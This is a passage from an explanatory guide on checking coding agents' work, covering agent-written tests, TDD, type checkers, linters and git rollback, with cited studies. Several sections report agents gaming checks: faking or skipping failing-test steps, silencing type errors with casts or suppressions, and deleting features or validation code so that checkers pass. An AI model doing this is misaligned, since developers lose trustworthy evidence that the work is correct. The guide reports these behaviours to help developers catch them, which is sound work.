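Maintainers refused some changes over style or the project's conventions, which tests don't check. They refused others because they found that the change did not solve the problem or broke other code. These false passes occurred in mature projects whose tests are probably better than most. The tests rarely failed a correct change here. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found a wrongly failed change for only one problem, though METR, unlike OpenAI, had not singled out the hardest problems.

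The agents had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without CI and were told to overlook missing tests.

Outside the experiment, missing tests do not seem to keep agents' work out of projects. In the data of Dipongkor and colleagues, project owners merged 77% of the pull requests that changed code but not tests, and 62% of those that included test changes. The pull requests without tests may have been smaller or simpler, but these figures don't measure that.

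## Tests that the agent writes itself

Existing tests rarely show whether a new feature works or a newly reported bug is gone, so somebody has to write new ones. It is easiest to have the agent that just wrote the code do this, but its tests will then be based on the same understanding of the request as its code.

### When the code and its test share a mistake

The shop wants 10% off, and the agent has taken that to mean $10 off. It writes `return price - 10`, and then it writes a test:

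```python
def test_sale_price():
    assert sale_price(100) == 90
    assert sale_price(200) == 190
```

The run passes and diff coverage is 100%. The second assertion uses the $200 price, which exposed the fault when the expected result was 180. Here the assertion passes because the agent worked out its expected result, 190, from the same misreading. More tests from the agent would not help, since one at $50 would expect 40. If a colleague later corrects the function, the suite fails, and an agent told to get the tests passing may put the subtraction back.

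*TDD inside the agent loop*, an article by a consultant at the software company Thoughtworks, describes an experiment in which an agent built a small reporting program. The program added a headcount into a total in dollars, and one of the agent's own tests required the wrong sum. Other tests got the "expected" answer by running the code they were checking, so they would have passed whatever the code did.

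A test can also have a correct expected value and still miss the fault, as the one at $100 did. Dan Luu (2026), in *agentic testing*, had agents write a program for Zstd, a data compression format, several thousand times. The agents often overlooked that the format reads some bits in reverse order. Many tested the bit order, but with palindromes, which are the same in both directions. For a feature that handles four streams of data, some agents tested with four identical streams, so a program that mixed them up would still pass.

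*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran 30 merged pull requests in which agents had tried to speed up existing code and had also changed a test. In 14 of them, the new code behaved differently from the old code on inputs that no test covered.

### Who writes the tests, and when

If the agent writes the tests after the code, it can run the function and copy the output into the assertion. The programmer Yossi Kreinin, whom Luu quotes, thinks that tests with fixed inputs and outputs encourage this in people as much as in machines.

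The alternative most likely to catch a misreading is to have the agent write the tests first and a developer approve them before any code exists. A developer who sees `sale_price(200) == 190` and knows that it should be 180 can correct it in seconds, without reading the function. This works less well when the developer is also unsure what the shop wants, or approves forty tests at a glance. Developers can also write the test cases themselves, in code or plain language, and have the agent make them pass. According to *TDD inside the agent loop*, however, developers most commonly tell the agent to write tests first but don't review them.

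A developer can also open a separate session and give it the request but not the code, so the second agent can't copy the function's output. But if the request was ambiguous, the same model may well misread it the same way twice. Luu's runs give some reason to worry about this. Luu told some agents to use differential testing, feeding the same inputs to independent implementations and comparing the results. None of them built two complete implementations, and where a comparison might have caught a bug, the agents wrote the same bug into both versions. They worked within one session, though, so separate sessions might do better. When Luu told agents to audit their finished code, 42 of 160 handed the audit to an independent agent, and those runs scored worse than the others. Luu points out that agents may have asked for a second opinion mainly when the work was already going badly.

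### Why the test has to fail first

Test-driven development (TDD) in its strict form fixes the order of work. Willison (2026) recommends it for agents under the name "red/green TDD", after the colours in which many tools show failing and passing tests. Suppose that the shop has been taking off a flat $10 and now wants 10% instead:

1. The agent writes a test for the new rule, `assert sale_price(200) == 180`.
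2. It runs the test on the old code and sees it fail, with 190 where the test expects 180.
3. It changes the function until the test passes.
4. It runs the whole suite, tidies the code and runs the suite again.
5. It starts on the next piece of behaviour with another failing test.

The second step is useful even though the developer already knows that the new rule isn't there yet. If the agent had chosen a price of $100, the test would have passed on the old code, and a developer who skipped this step would wrongly take the later pass as evidence that the change worked.

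The test also has to fail for the right reason. If `sale_price` doesn't exist yet, any test that calls it fails with an unknown-name error, even one that asserts nothing. The agent can avoid this by first writing a placeholder that returns the price unchanged. The test then fails because 200 is not 180, which shows that the assertion works.

*TestEvo-Bench* (2026) uses the same criterion to grade agents, counting the tests they write for a code change as successful if they fail on the old code and pass on the new. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded 77.5% of the time. In 19.9% of cases, the tests were redundant, meaning that they passed on the old code too. Requiring new tests to fail on the old code first would expose the redundant ones.

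It would not expose the test that expects 190 for a brand-new function. That test fails on the placeholder and passes once the agent has written the subtraction, so every step is followed correctly. A failure followed by a pass shows that the test responds to the change, but whether the change is the one the shop wanted depends on where the expected value came from. A developer also cannot assume that an unsupervised agent did the second step. The agents in *TDD inside the agent loop* sometimes skipped or faked it, or wrote so much code for one test that the next passed immediately.

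### Telling an agent to use a testing technique

If agents test badly by default, developers could try naming a better technique in the prompt. Luu tested this in September 2026 by asking Codex, with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, to implement Zstd in Rust from its public specification. Luu compared four "skills" (files of instructions that an agent can load) and 26 versions of the prompt, one of which gave no instructions about testing. Luu ran each 80 times at medium reasoning effort and 80 times at very high, and measured the share of runs that passed every held-out test.

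Luu wrote down predictions in advance, most of them cautious. Luu was 55% confident that TDD would do worse, 52% that formal methods (mathematically proving properties of a program) would not do better, and 95% that adding "Make no mistakes" would have no effect.

| Instruction | What the technique involves | What happened in 160 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Writing each test before its code | Twice as many tests, but correctness below average |
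| Property-based testing | Stating a rule that holds for all inputs, which a library then tries on generated ones | Mostly weak rules, but some real bugs found; among the best scores |
| Fuzzing | Running the program on masses of random or altered inputs | Mostly nonsense that the program rightly rejected |
| Differential testing | Comparing independent implementations | Third-worst correctness |
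| Audit | Rereading the finished code for faults | 151 runs claimed to find one; best at very high effort, below average at medium |
| "Make no mistakes" | Nothing | Indistinguishable from no instruction |

None of the instructions improved results by much, and runs without any scored well above average. The agents mostly wrote the tests they would have written anyway, using whatever framework the prompt named. With formal methods, they likewise proved facts about arithmetic that had never caused bugs. Luu warns against reading much into the exact order of the scores. For example, one popular skill scored almost as well as no instruction, but largely because the runs that ignored it or opened it late did so well.

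The techniques may be sound. In about half of the 10 fuzzing runs where agents generated properly structured random inputs, they found real bugs. A property-based test could also catch the shop's mistake. Under any percentage discount, doubling the price should double the sale price, but the flat $10 discount gives $90 for a $100 item and $190 for a $200 item. However, somebody has to think of that rule. An agent that believes the discount is flat would more naturally test that the sale price is always $10 lower, and that test would pass on a thousand random prices.

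A short skill that Luu wrote scored highest. It told agents to list likely mistakes before coding and to pick test inputs for which a plausible wrong reading gives a different result, like testing at $200 instead of $100. Luu says it didn't work as intended. In one run, the agent correctly named reversed bits as a risk but still tested for them with a palindrome, which is the same in either order.

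The TDD result fits a smaller experiment in *TDD inside the agent loop*, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote small pieces of business logic, some with TDD and some without, and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the results without knowing which was which. The TDD versions were slightly worse overall and used at least three times as many tokens (the units in which models process text), although much of that was cheap rereading. Opus attributed the difference in quality to planning. Without TDD, the agent designed the whole program before writing any of it, whereas with TDD it designed the program one test at a time and left out behaviour that no test covered.

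The instruction doubled the number of tests in Luu's runs but reduced it in the first medium-sized task at Thoughtworks, where the TDD versions had 30 and 34 tests and the others had 75 and 107. Neither change led to better code, so the number of tests is a poor guide to their quality. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that checks whether agents' tests catch broken code, similarly found that better models write fewer and more precise tests.

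These results contradict Willison's description of red/green TDD as a way "to get better results out of a coding agent", at least for an agent working alone on new code with a full specification. Luu's runs cover one model and mostly one task. *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, a later version of the post, adds that 40 runs per condition on the email protocol IMAP gave similar results. Neither experiment tested red/green TDD with a developer approving each test.

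### Whether agents that write tests solve more tasks

A test that the agent throws away could still help it fix a bug. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) first compared six models on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, using the same simple agent for each. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the problems and wrote a new test file for 2.4% of them, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote one for 97.6%.

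Those models also differ in many other ways, so the researchers then changed the instructions for four of them. They told the two that wrote fewer tests to write at least one new test file, and told the two that wrote more not to write any.

| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input text processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
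| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in the number of problems solved is statistically significant. Both models that stopped writing tests solved slightly fewer problems, and the data for Kimi are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The tests may therefore help a little, but with them the models process up to twice as much text. Each model had only one run per problem and instruction, which leaves a lot of room for chance. With the new instruction, GPT-5.2 solved 27 problems it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved.

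Much of the test code that the agents wrote printed values for the model to look at instead of checking them. The test files that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for problems it solved contained on average 5 assertions and 20 of these print statements. Printing can help an agent understand a program, but it can't catch a later regression, because a printed value never makes a test fail.

*SWE-Doctor* (2026) presents more favourable evidence on tests for bug fixes. Its agent writes several tests to reproduce a reported bug and studies what the program does as they run. In its developers' own evaluation, it solved 75.7% of SWE-bench Verified, 2.0 percentage points more than the simple agent that Chen and colleagues used, at nearly twice the cost ($0.43 against $0.23 per problem). On the harder SWE-Bench Pro, it beat two simpler agents by 8.0 to 8.9 points. The gain may come from the extra diagnosis and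 not from the tests, and SWE-Bench Pro has the broken tasks that OpenAI's audit found. Still, a failing test ought to be most useful to an agent when it reproduces a bug, because the faulty code already exists and the expected result comes from the person who reported the bug, not from the agent.

### What agents add to real test suites

When tests are merged into a shared project, other people have to maintain them. In October 2026, Milanese and colleagues published a comparison of 114,134 pull requests merged into 391 Java projects between January 2025 and April 2026, of which 18,375 showed traces of a coding agent. Within a typical project, and for changes of equal size, 55.0% of pull requests with an agent changed test code, compared with 45.8% of those without. The pooled rates are nearly equal, at 60.1% and 59.4%, but agents are more common in projects that test less.

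Compared with pull requests made without an agent, about 7 to 10 more in every 100 made with an agent add a test, 5 to 8 fewer modify a test, and 1 to 4 fewer delete one. The added tests look much like those of human developers in the same project. Of the agents' tests, 6.4% lack a check that can fail, against 10.6% of the developers' tests, though part of that gap may be because developers more often put their checks in shared helper code.

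This is compatible with the Java pull requests in which Dipongkor and colleagues counted 82 deleted tests and only 31 added, because agents can delete tests less often than people do and still delete many in a handful of cases. Milanese and colleagues counted pull requests that delete at least one test, so a clean-up that removes 40 tests counts once. Dipongkor and colleagues counted the tests themselves, and only in a few dozen pull requests where the agent's test changes had not raised coverage. That selection leaves out most of the pull requests in which agents added useful tests. They also had no human pull requests for comparison.

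Milanese and colleagues could measure coverage in only 95 of the 391 projects, because the others would not build or their tests would not finish. There they detected no difference between agent and human pull requests in how much of the changed program code the tests ran. In pull requests that changed only tests, the agents' tests covered 11.1 percentage points less of the code they exercised, but this result comes from 11 projects. Most of the 391 projects are small and young, with a median of three GitHub stars. Some of the pull requests counted as human probably involved an agent that left no trace. The study could not determine whether the expected values in the new tests are correct, and they could be wrong if an agent misread the task the same way in its code and its tests.

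*Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) examined pull requests that agents opened in popular projects up to July 2025, checking whether test files from the initial submission changed again before the pull request closed. They did in 59% of cases for Devin, 45% for GitHub Copilot, 39% for Cursor, 34% for Claude Code and 4% for Codex.

The 4% doesn't mean that Codex wrote the best tests, because half of its pull requests with tests closed within about a minute of opening, too soon for anyone to revise them. The median for Devin was over 38 hours. The researchers also could not tell whether a person or the agent made the later changes, or whether the test had been wrong or the code had changed. Still, when a pull request stayed open long enough for a review, the agent's first version of the tests was often changed.

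### Tests that pass but check the old behaviour

Agents' reluctance to modify existing tests matters when the intended behaviour changes. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three effects of such a change on a test suite. When the shop changes its discount from $10 off to 10% off, the test that expects a $200 item to cost $190 fails, so it is breaking. The test that expects a $100 item to cost $90 is stale because it would pass under either rule. A test for prices under $10, where the old rule gave a negative price, is missing.

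Their real example is a change to how jsoup, a Java library for reading web pages, lays out its output. Several tests failed at once, but another kept passing because the change affected line breaks, which that test removed before comparing the output. The developer rewrote that test to compare the formatted text and added a test for the new layout.

Shang and colleagues gave agents 314 such changes from 10 Java projects, without the developers' test changes, and asked them to find and update the affected tests. They scored the search with F1, which combines the share of affected tests that the agent finds with the share of its picks that are correct. All seven combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code and Codex, scored between 45.7% and 49.4%. The average on stale tests was about 36%, the score an agent would get if it found a third of them and 40% of its picks were correct.

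According to their logs, the agents ran the suite, repaired what failed and ran it again, so they missed stale tests, which still pass. The score is somewhat harsh because it treats the developers' own edits as the right answer and penalises an agent for flagging a test that the developers overlooked. Still, the agents' scores were nearly identical, which suggests that switching to another agent would not have helped much. Even an exhaustive trace of which tests depend on the changed code found only 66% of the affected tests. A developer who changes a pricing rule therefore has to tell the agent which old expectations no longer hold, rather than rely on the suite to reveal them.

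## Type checkers, compilers and linters

Type checkers, compilers and linters read source code without running it, so they can find faults in lines that no test runs. But they have no description of the program's purpose, so they miss a lot of wrong code.

### What each tool sees

Developers can get more out of a type checker by declaring narrower types than "number". Suppose that some parts of the shop's program keep prices in dollars and others in cents:

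```python
from typing import NewType

Dollars = NewType("Dollars", float)
Cents = NewType("Cents", int)

def sale_price(price: Dollars) -> Dollars:
    return Dollars(price - 10)

stored_price = Cents(20000)
sale_price(stored_price)
```

Python ignores these labels when it runs the program. It would subtract 10 from 20,000, and the shop would charge $199.90 for a $200 item, or $19,990 if the next function reads the result as dollars. The type checker mypy reports the last line before anything runs:

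```
error: Argument 1 to "sale_price" has incompatible type "Cents"; expected "Dollars"
```

The flat $10 discount still gets through, because `Dollars(price - 10)` is as well typed as `Dollars(price * 0.9)`.

A compiler translates source code into a form a computer can run. In languages such as Rust and Java, it also checks types and produces no program if the check fails. Python has no such step, so its users add a separate tool like mypy. TypeScript is JavaScript with type declarations, and its compiler, tsc, checks them.

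Type checkers, compilers and linters tend to be fast and repeatable because they don't have to run the program, fill a database or wait for a network. They can also check lines that tests don't run, which were most of the added lines in the Python pull requests that Dipongkor and colleagues measured. Type checkers depend more on what the code's author writes. For example, mypy by default skips the body of any function that an agent writes without type annotations.

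Type checking changes which bugs remain. *From Logic to Toolchains* (Tang, Alimadadi and Sumner, 2026) classified 633 bug reports from 16 popular TypeScript projects. Traditional type errors were rarer than in earlier studies of JavaScript. Most reports concerned build tools and configuration, misuse of programming interfaces, or mishandled errors in code that waits for something, such as a network reply. Bug reports omit errors that the compiler caught before release, so the study doesn't measure how many it caught.

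### Type errors as feedback to an agent

A type error gives the agent a file, a line and often the expected type. That is more than many test failures provide, but the agent still has to act on it. *Opera* (2026) reproduces a session in which an agent was changing a function in Proton Mail's web client to accept any text as a label. The compiler printed two errors. The agent fixed one, then started searching another file while the compiler kept printing the other. A second model, acting as a critic, had to point it back to the remaining error. After the agent fixed that too, the compiler still printed 31 errors, all in files outside the task. In a project like this, a developer can't require zero errors, and the agent has to pick out the errors from its own change in a long list. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) cautions that models also misread compiler messages.

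Repairs also cost money. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, gave five models programming problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, controlling for difficulty. Token use varied widely and consistently between languages, partly because the agents repeatedly wrote code that did not compile when they used languages they were less familiar with.

It is unclear whether agents do better in typed languages overall. The case for types comes from *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a company that switched from Anthropic's Opus to a GLM model running on its own computers. After the switch, the study's measure of later repair work rose from 48.4% to 86.8% in Python, but only from 41.7% to 63.3% in TypeScript. The paper's proposed explanation is that the TypeScript compiler caught some of the GLM model's errors while the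 agent was still working, before they led to separate repair commits. The gap between the languages was not statistically significant in either period alone, and a company rarely uses its two languages for the same kind of work.

Luu held the task constant instead and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a Zstd decompressor from the specification in many languages. At medium reasoning effort, languages without type checking before the run did somewhat better. At the highest effort the results were mixed, though a couple of typed languages did best. In a second experiment, where the task was to write a version of the document converter Pandoc, neither group had a clear advantage. Luu had guessed with 60% confidence that typed languages would do somewhat better at the highest effort and, if forced to choose, would now call the guess wrong. More popular languages did better on both tasks, but the correlation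 was weak.

These comparisons are of little use to a developer with an existing Python project, who is deciding whether to turn on mypy, not whether to rewrite the project in Rust. Dollar figures are a better guide. The type checker is worth having if the project's likely mistakes would show up as type errors.

### Lint rules that state the repair

Linters come with general rules, and developers can add rules of their own that hold only in one project. They then write the error message too, and can use it to tell the agent what to do:

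```
checkout.py:41  Do not call round() on a price.
Use money.round_price() instead. Do not disable this rule.
```

A general-purpose linter would give only the equivalent of the first line, if it had the rule at all. An agent that reads only that line may write its own rounding function, which satisfies the rule but leaves the shop with two ways of rounding.

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) gives some support for the second line. When an agent made an invalid move, messages that also listed the permitted alternatives raised the success rate by 36 percentage points for one model and 40 for another. Writing the message as a structured record rather than ordinary prose made no difference to success. However, the agents were playing a text adventure game, where the list of permitted moves is short and complete.

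*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tested a similar idea on real code. The experiment used 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects, containing 31 planted defects. Most of the defects broke a project rule, such as a ban on console output in certain files or on one layer of the program importing another. Claude Code tried to repair each pull request five times by itself and five times with findings from a checker, which gave the location and goal of each repair but no code. A run counted as a repair only if the result compiled and kept the feature.

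| Model | Repaired without findings | Repaired with findings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% |

The findings helped mainly with rules that an agent could not infer from the code. When someone had renamed a function without updating its callers, the models nearly always found and fixed the fault without findings. When the defect broke a rule about the project's architecture, they fixed it in 5 to 19 of 45 runs without findings and in 35 to 45 with them. Sonnet with findings cost $0.17 per change, compared with $0.91 for the larger Fable without them.

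Wynter works for the company that sells the checker, and the two groups of agents had different instructions. Agents given the checker's findings could also take a second session. Most importantly, Wynter had configured the checker with each project's rules, including the kinds that the planted defects broke. When Wynter ran nine free linters, analysers and compilers with standard settings, together they detected 8 of the 31 defects, and the Rust build tools caught 6 of those. Several of these tools accept custom rules, so the result is best read as much stronger evidence for writing a project's rules in a form that a program can check than for buying a particular program.

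Agents can also rely too much on a checker. One pull request broke four calls to the same function, and the checker reported only one of them. Haiku, the smallest model, fixed only that call in four out of five runs. Without the checker, it repaired all four calls in every run. Developers can reduce this risk with a custom message instructing the agent to look for the same fault elsewhere.

Checks can also raise false alarms. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that static analysis tools produce many warnings, some of them false, and reports that language models are 69–81% accurate at deciding which ones matter. An agent told to clear every warning will edit correct code to do so. A few strict rules that are almost always right are therefore a better gate than a linter's full set of rules.

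### After an edit, before a commit, in CI

| When the check runs | What it is good at catching | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| After each edit | A wrong name or type, while the agent is still working on that line | One run per edit, and false alarms in the middle of a change |
| Before a commit | Errors left over at the end of a piece of work | A pause at every commit, which anyone can avoid with `git commit --no-verify` |
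| In CI | Errors in files the agent never opened, and checks that somebody skipped | Minutes of waiting, by which time the agent may have finished |

After an edit, a hook in the agent tool runs the check. This works better if the hook reports errors to the agent than if it rejects the edit. If the agent gives `sale_price` a second required argument, every existing call is wrong until the agent updates it, so a hook that rejected edits with errors would prevent the agent from starting the change. Linters that fix code automatically cause a related problem. An agent often adds an import in one edit and the code that uses it in the next, and the linter may delete the import as unused between the two.

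Hooks can check more than types. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes agents that add type declarations to old JavaScript projects, which may have no tests. Type declarations shouldn't change what a program does, so for this task, comparing the code with the original version replaces a test suite. After each edit, a hook converts the code to plain JavaScript and alerts the agent if the result differs from the original.

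A compiler can also check much smaller pieces of code before they run. In *LACUNA* (2026), a Scala program leaves a gap where it needs a value of a certain type, and a model writes the code to fill it. The system runs that code only if it compiles in place; otherwise, the model gets the compiler's messages and can try again. This keeps out values of the wrong type, but an incorrect price of the right type would still get through.

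Wynter's agents had no build tools, and 50 of the 851 repairs that looked correct from the text of the code did not compile. All 50 were in Rust or C++. A check after each edit could have reported these errors while the agent was still working, and CI would have reported them later.

### Getting rid of an error without fixing it

The correct repair for the mixed-up call is `sale_price(Dollars(stored_price / 100))`. An agent has at least four other ways to make mypy stop complaining:

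| Method | What the agent writes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling the value (a cast) | `sale_price(Dollars(stored_price))` | mypy now takes the item to cost 20,000 dollars |
| Suppression | `sale_price(stored_price)  # type: ignore` | mypy ignores errors on this line |
| Catch-all type | `def sale_price(price: Any) -> Any:` | mypy accepts any argument in every call to the function |
| Relaxed setting | `disable_error_code = ["arg-type"]` | mypy stops reporting this kind of error in the whole project |

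The wrong relabelling is the correct repair without the `/ 100`, so a reviewer who skims the diff could easily take it for a proper conversion. A suppression is easier to spot and affects one line. The settings change does the most damage and is in a configuration file that reviewers may not open.

In TypeScript pull requests, agents use the catch-all type `any` more often than human developers do, and they also use more constructs that bypass the type check. Projects still accept agents' TypeScript pull requests at a higher rate than humans', so review does not reliably filter out such code.

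Some suppressions are justified, because a type checker can reject code that works. The agents in *AgenticTyper* suppress an error when they can't remove it without changing the program's behaviour. If they think the error is a real bug, they mark it for a human, and otherwise they write a neutral explanation beside it. They use the comment `@ts-expect-error`, which tsc reports as unnecessary if the error later disappears.

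A ban on suppressions is impractical in most older projects because they already contain many. Teams can instead make CI count them and reject any change that raises the total, so nobody has to clean up the whole project first. If the shared code has 212 suppressions and a pull request would bring it to 214, the check fails. If a pull request lowers the number to 209, that becomes the new limit. When a new suppression is justified, a developer raises the limit in a separate, visible change.

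An agent can remove a harmless suppression and add a harmful one without changing the number of suppressions. A plain search for `type: ignore` also misses catch-all types, casts and relaxed settings. The team can count `Any` and explicit casts in the same way, and can require a person to approve every edit to the checker's settings. These counts would not flag `Dollars(stored_price)`, so the shop would need a test for that.

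An agent can also clear a complaint by deleting the code that caused it. When given no findings from the checker, Fable cleared the defects by removing the new feature in 44 of Wynter's 125 runs, more often than either smaller model. With a checker that reported defects but not deletions, the models still removed the feature, Haiku in 19 runs, Sonnet in 29 and Fable in 17. When the checker also reported deleted files, these counts fell to 7, 2 and 0. Some agents got around this check too. In 8 of the 70 Python repairs made with it on, they satisfied a rule about layers by deleting the function that validated the data but keeping its file. The linter run and the count of suppressions are both clean after such a deletion, so the developer would have to notice it in the diff or have a test for the validation.

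### Static measures of code that keeps working

Linters and similar tools can also measure how hard code will be to maintain, which tests don't address. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025, dating each adoption by the first commit of a Cursor configuration file. It compared changes in these projects with changes over the same months in 1,380 similar projects without Cursor.

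He and colleagues found that projects adopting Cursor added three to five times as many lines in the first month as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from SonarQube, a static analysis tool, rose by 30% and code complexity rose by 42%, and both stayed up. Most of the rise in warnings came with the growth of the code. After accounting for code size, they found no separate effect of Cursor on warnings, but complexity was still 9% higher. In their model, a project whose warnings double goes on to add about half as many lines.

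The study has no data on how much anyone used Cursor after committing the file, and some of the warnings are probably false. The adoptions also predate the more reliable agents of late 2025. Still, because the number of warnings is linked to codebase size, a cap on the total will eventually block ordinary growth. A team can avoid this by forbidding only new warnings in the lines of the diff.

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, observed the same decline under controlled conditions. They gave agents with 15 different models 36 programming problems, each divided into 3 to 8 stages. At every stage, the agent had to extend its own earlier code to meet a new requirement, without seeing the tests. The researchers measured two things that the agents were not told about. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural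 erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex:

*mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)*

*erosion = mass of the functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions*

Cyclomatic complexity is roughly the number of decisions in a function plus one. A program with one function of complexity 20 and 100 lines (mass 20 × √100 = 200) and two small functions of mass 20 each has an erosion of 200/240, or 83%. If the agent splits the large function into four, each with complexity 6 and 25 lines, erosion falls to zero.

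Agents tended to do the reverse and add each new requirement to an existing function. On one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. Erosion rose in 77% of all attempts and verbosity in 75.5%. Agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 human-maintained Python projects. Erosion also rose in 53% of the human projects. Orlanski and colleagues report that agents' erosion grows five times faster per step, but this comparison is less fair because a stage adds a whole feature, while a human commit may change a few lines.

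Between the first stage and the last, the pass rate on the tests that check each new feature most thoroughly fell only from 62.7% to 57.7%, while the average number of functions with a complexity of 10 or more rose from 3.6 to 23.7. A developer who watched only that pass rate would have missed most of the decline in the code. The programs did have faults, and even the best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of stages.

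A linter with the wrong rules would also have missed the change. Duplicated code grew by 96% over the course of a problem, while violations of the 137 patterns, relative to the size of the code, grew by only 0.3%. Rules that limit duplication and the complexity of each function would have reported the change.

Agents started with better code when the prompt listed bad habits to avoid. With that prompt, GPT-5.5's erosion averaged 0.21 instead of 0.49, but the model passed every test at only 9.2% of stages. The code still got worse from stage to stage for all but one model. Orlanski and colleagues did not try feeding the scores back to the agents, so it is unclear whether a complexity limit in the agent's loop would slow the decline or only lead the agent to split long functions arbitrarily.

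## Commits, checkpoints and rollback

When a check fails or a developer dislikes a diff, the quickest remedy is often to go back to the last version that worked. Git can restore that version only if it was committed, and only for the files Git tracks.

### One step, then a commit

Suppose the shop wants to change its discount from $10 off to 10% off, and also to show the old price crossed out on the product page. A developer who works in small steps gives the agent only the first job and goes through this cycle:

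1. Start from a clean commit. The command `git status` should report nothing to commit. Any half-finished edits of the developer's own go into a commit first, because otherwise they end up in the same diff as the agent's.
2. Ask for one small step, such as "change the discount to 10% and nothing else".
3. Run the tests, the type checker and the linter.
4. Read the diff.
5. Commit the change, or discard everything since the last commit.

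Then the developer repeats the cycle for the crossed-out price. Huang and colleagues watched one participant do something similar, writing a long prompt for a complex change and telling the agent to "do just step 1".

The fourth and fifth steps are easy to get slightly wrong. A plain `git diff` omits any new file that hasn't been added to Git, so a developer can read the whole diff and miss a file that the agent created. Running `git add -A` first marks all changes, including new files, for the next commit, and `git diff --staged` then shows them all. Running `git add -A` also means that `git reset --hard` will remove the agent's new files along with its edits, instead of leaving the new files in the folder.

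Committing or discarding changes doesn't affect files that a project tells Git to ignore. These often include passwords, local databases and large data files, so a developer needs another way to save them.

### How often to commit

Suppose a task has ten steps, and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. The developer runs the checks after every *k* steps. If they pass, the developer commits. If they fail, the developer discards everything since the last commit, and the agent does those *k* steps again. All *k* steps are right with probability 0.9ᵏ, so the agent needs 1 ÷ 0.9ᵏ attempts on average to get through them. For the whole task:

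*expected steps = 10 ÷ 0.9ᵏ*

| Check and commit | Steps the agent carries out | Checks | Total if a check costs a tenth of a step | Total if a check costs as much as a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 11.1 | 11.1 | 12.2 | 22.2 |
| After every second step | 12.3 | 6.2 | 13.0 | 18.5 |
| After every fifth step | 16.9 | 3.4 | 17.3 | 20.3 |
| Only at the end | 28.7 | 2.9 | 29.0 | 31.5 |

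The value in the last row is high because ten steps in a row succeed only 35% of the time, and each failure means redoing all ten.

The second column assumes that checks take no time. If a check takes more than a quarter as long as a step, checking and committing after every second step is faster overall than doing so after every step. A test suite that runs in a minute may never reach that threshold, but one that takes an hour easily could. The time spent reading diffs matters less here, since a developer has roughly the same number of lines to read whether they come in ten pieces or one.

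The sum also assumes that the steps are independent, that a second attempt is no better than the first, and that the developer always discards a failed batch. Many developers ask the agent to repair it instead, which usually takes less work than starting over, so 28.7 is probably too high for them. On the other hand, a mistake in the second step can spoil the eight steps built on it, which the sum leaves out. The result also depends heavily on the 90% success rate per step. At 99%, checking after every step takes 10.1 steps and checking only at the end takes 11.1, so this argument for frequent commits is weaker when agents are more reliable.

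The least realistic assumption is that every fault shows up at the next check. If the checks catch only half of the faulty steps, about 5% of the steps the developer commits are wrong, and the finished task contains at least one fault 42% of the time. Committing after every step doesn't prevent this, but it makes the fault easier to find later.

### Four ways back

Git has several commands for undoing or tracing a change, and they differ in what they can destroy.

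| Command | What it does | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| `git restore` | Returns chosen files to their last staged or committed version | Uncommitted edits to those files |
| `git reset --hard` | Returns the branch and all tracked files to a chosen commit | All uncommitted edits, and later commits drop out of the branch |
| `git revert` | Adds a new commit that undoes an earlier one | Nothing |
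| `git bisect` | Searches the history for the commit that introduced a fault | Nothing |

Commits that a reset removes from a branch usually remain in Git's storage for some weeks, and a developer who knows where to look can restore them. Git has no such record of edits that nobody staged or committed. `git revert` is the better choice for a commit that colleagues already have, because a reset changes history they have copied. A revert can conflict with later commits that changed the same lines, and then someone has to decide by hand which version to keep.

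When a false pass lets a fault through, bisecting can find the commit that introduced it. Suppose the shop's discount was correct last month, an agent replaced it with the flat $10, and the only test used a $100 item. Two hundred commits later, a customer complains about a $200 item. The developer writes a test that expects $180 and gives Git one commit known to be good and one known to be bad. Git loads the commit halfway between, and the test result shows which half contains the fault. Each run halves the range, so about eight runs are enough for 200 commits, and `git bisect run` does them automatically. The developer has to keep the new test outside the project's history so that it is still available when Git loads older commits.

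A search through the commit history for the source of a fault ends at a single commit. If that commit changed 20 lines, the developer has little left to inspect, but if the agent delivered a whole feature as one commit of 2,000 lines, most of the work remains. The search also goes wrong if many old commits don't run, because the test then fails for unrelated reasons. SE-ML's *Rollback & Reversibility*, a guide to working with agents, recommends a commit after each verified unit of work, so that every rollback point corresponds to something meaningful.

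### Separate folders for parallel agents

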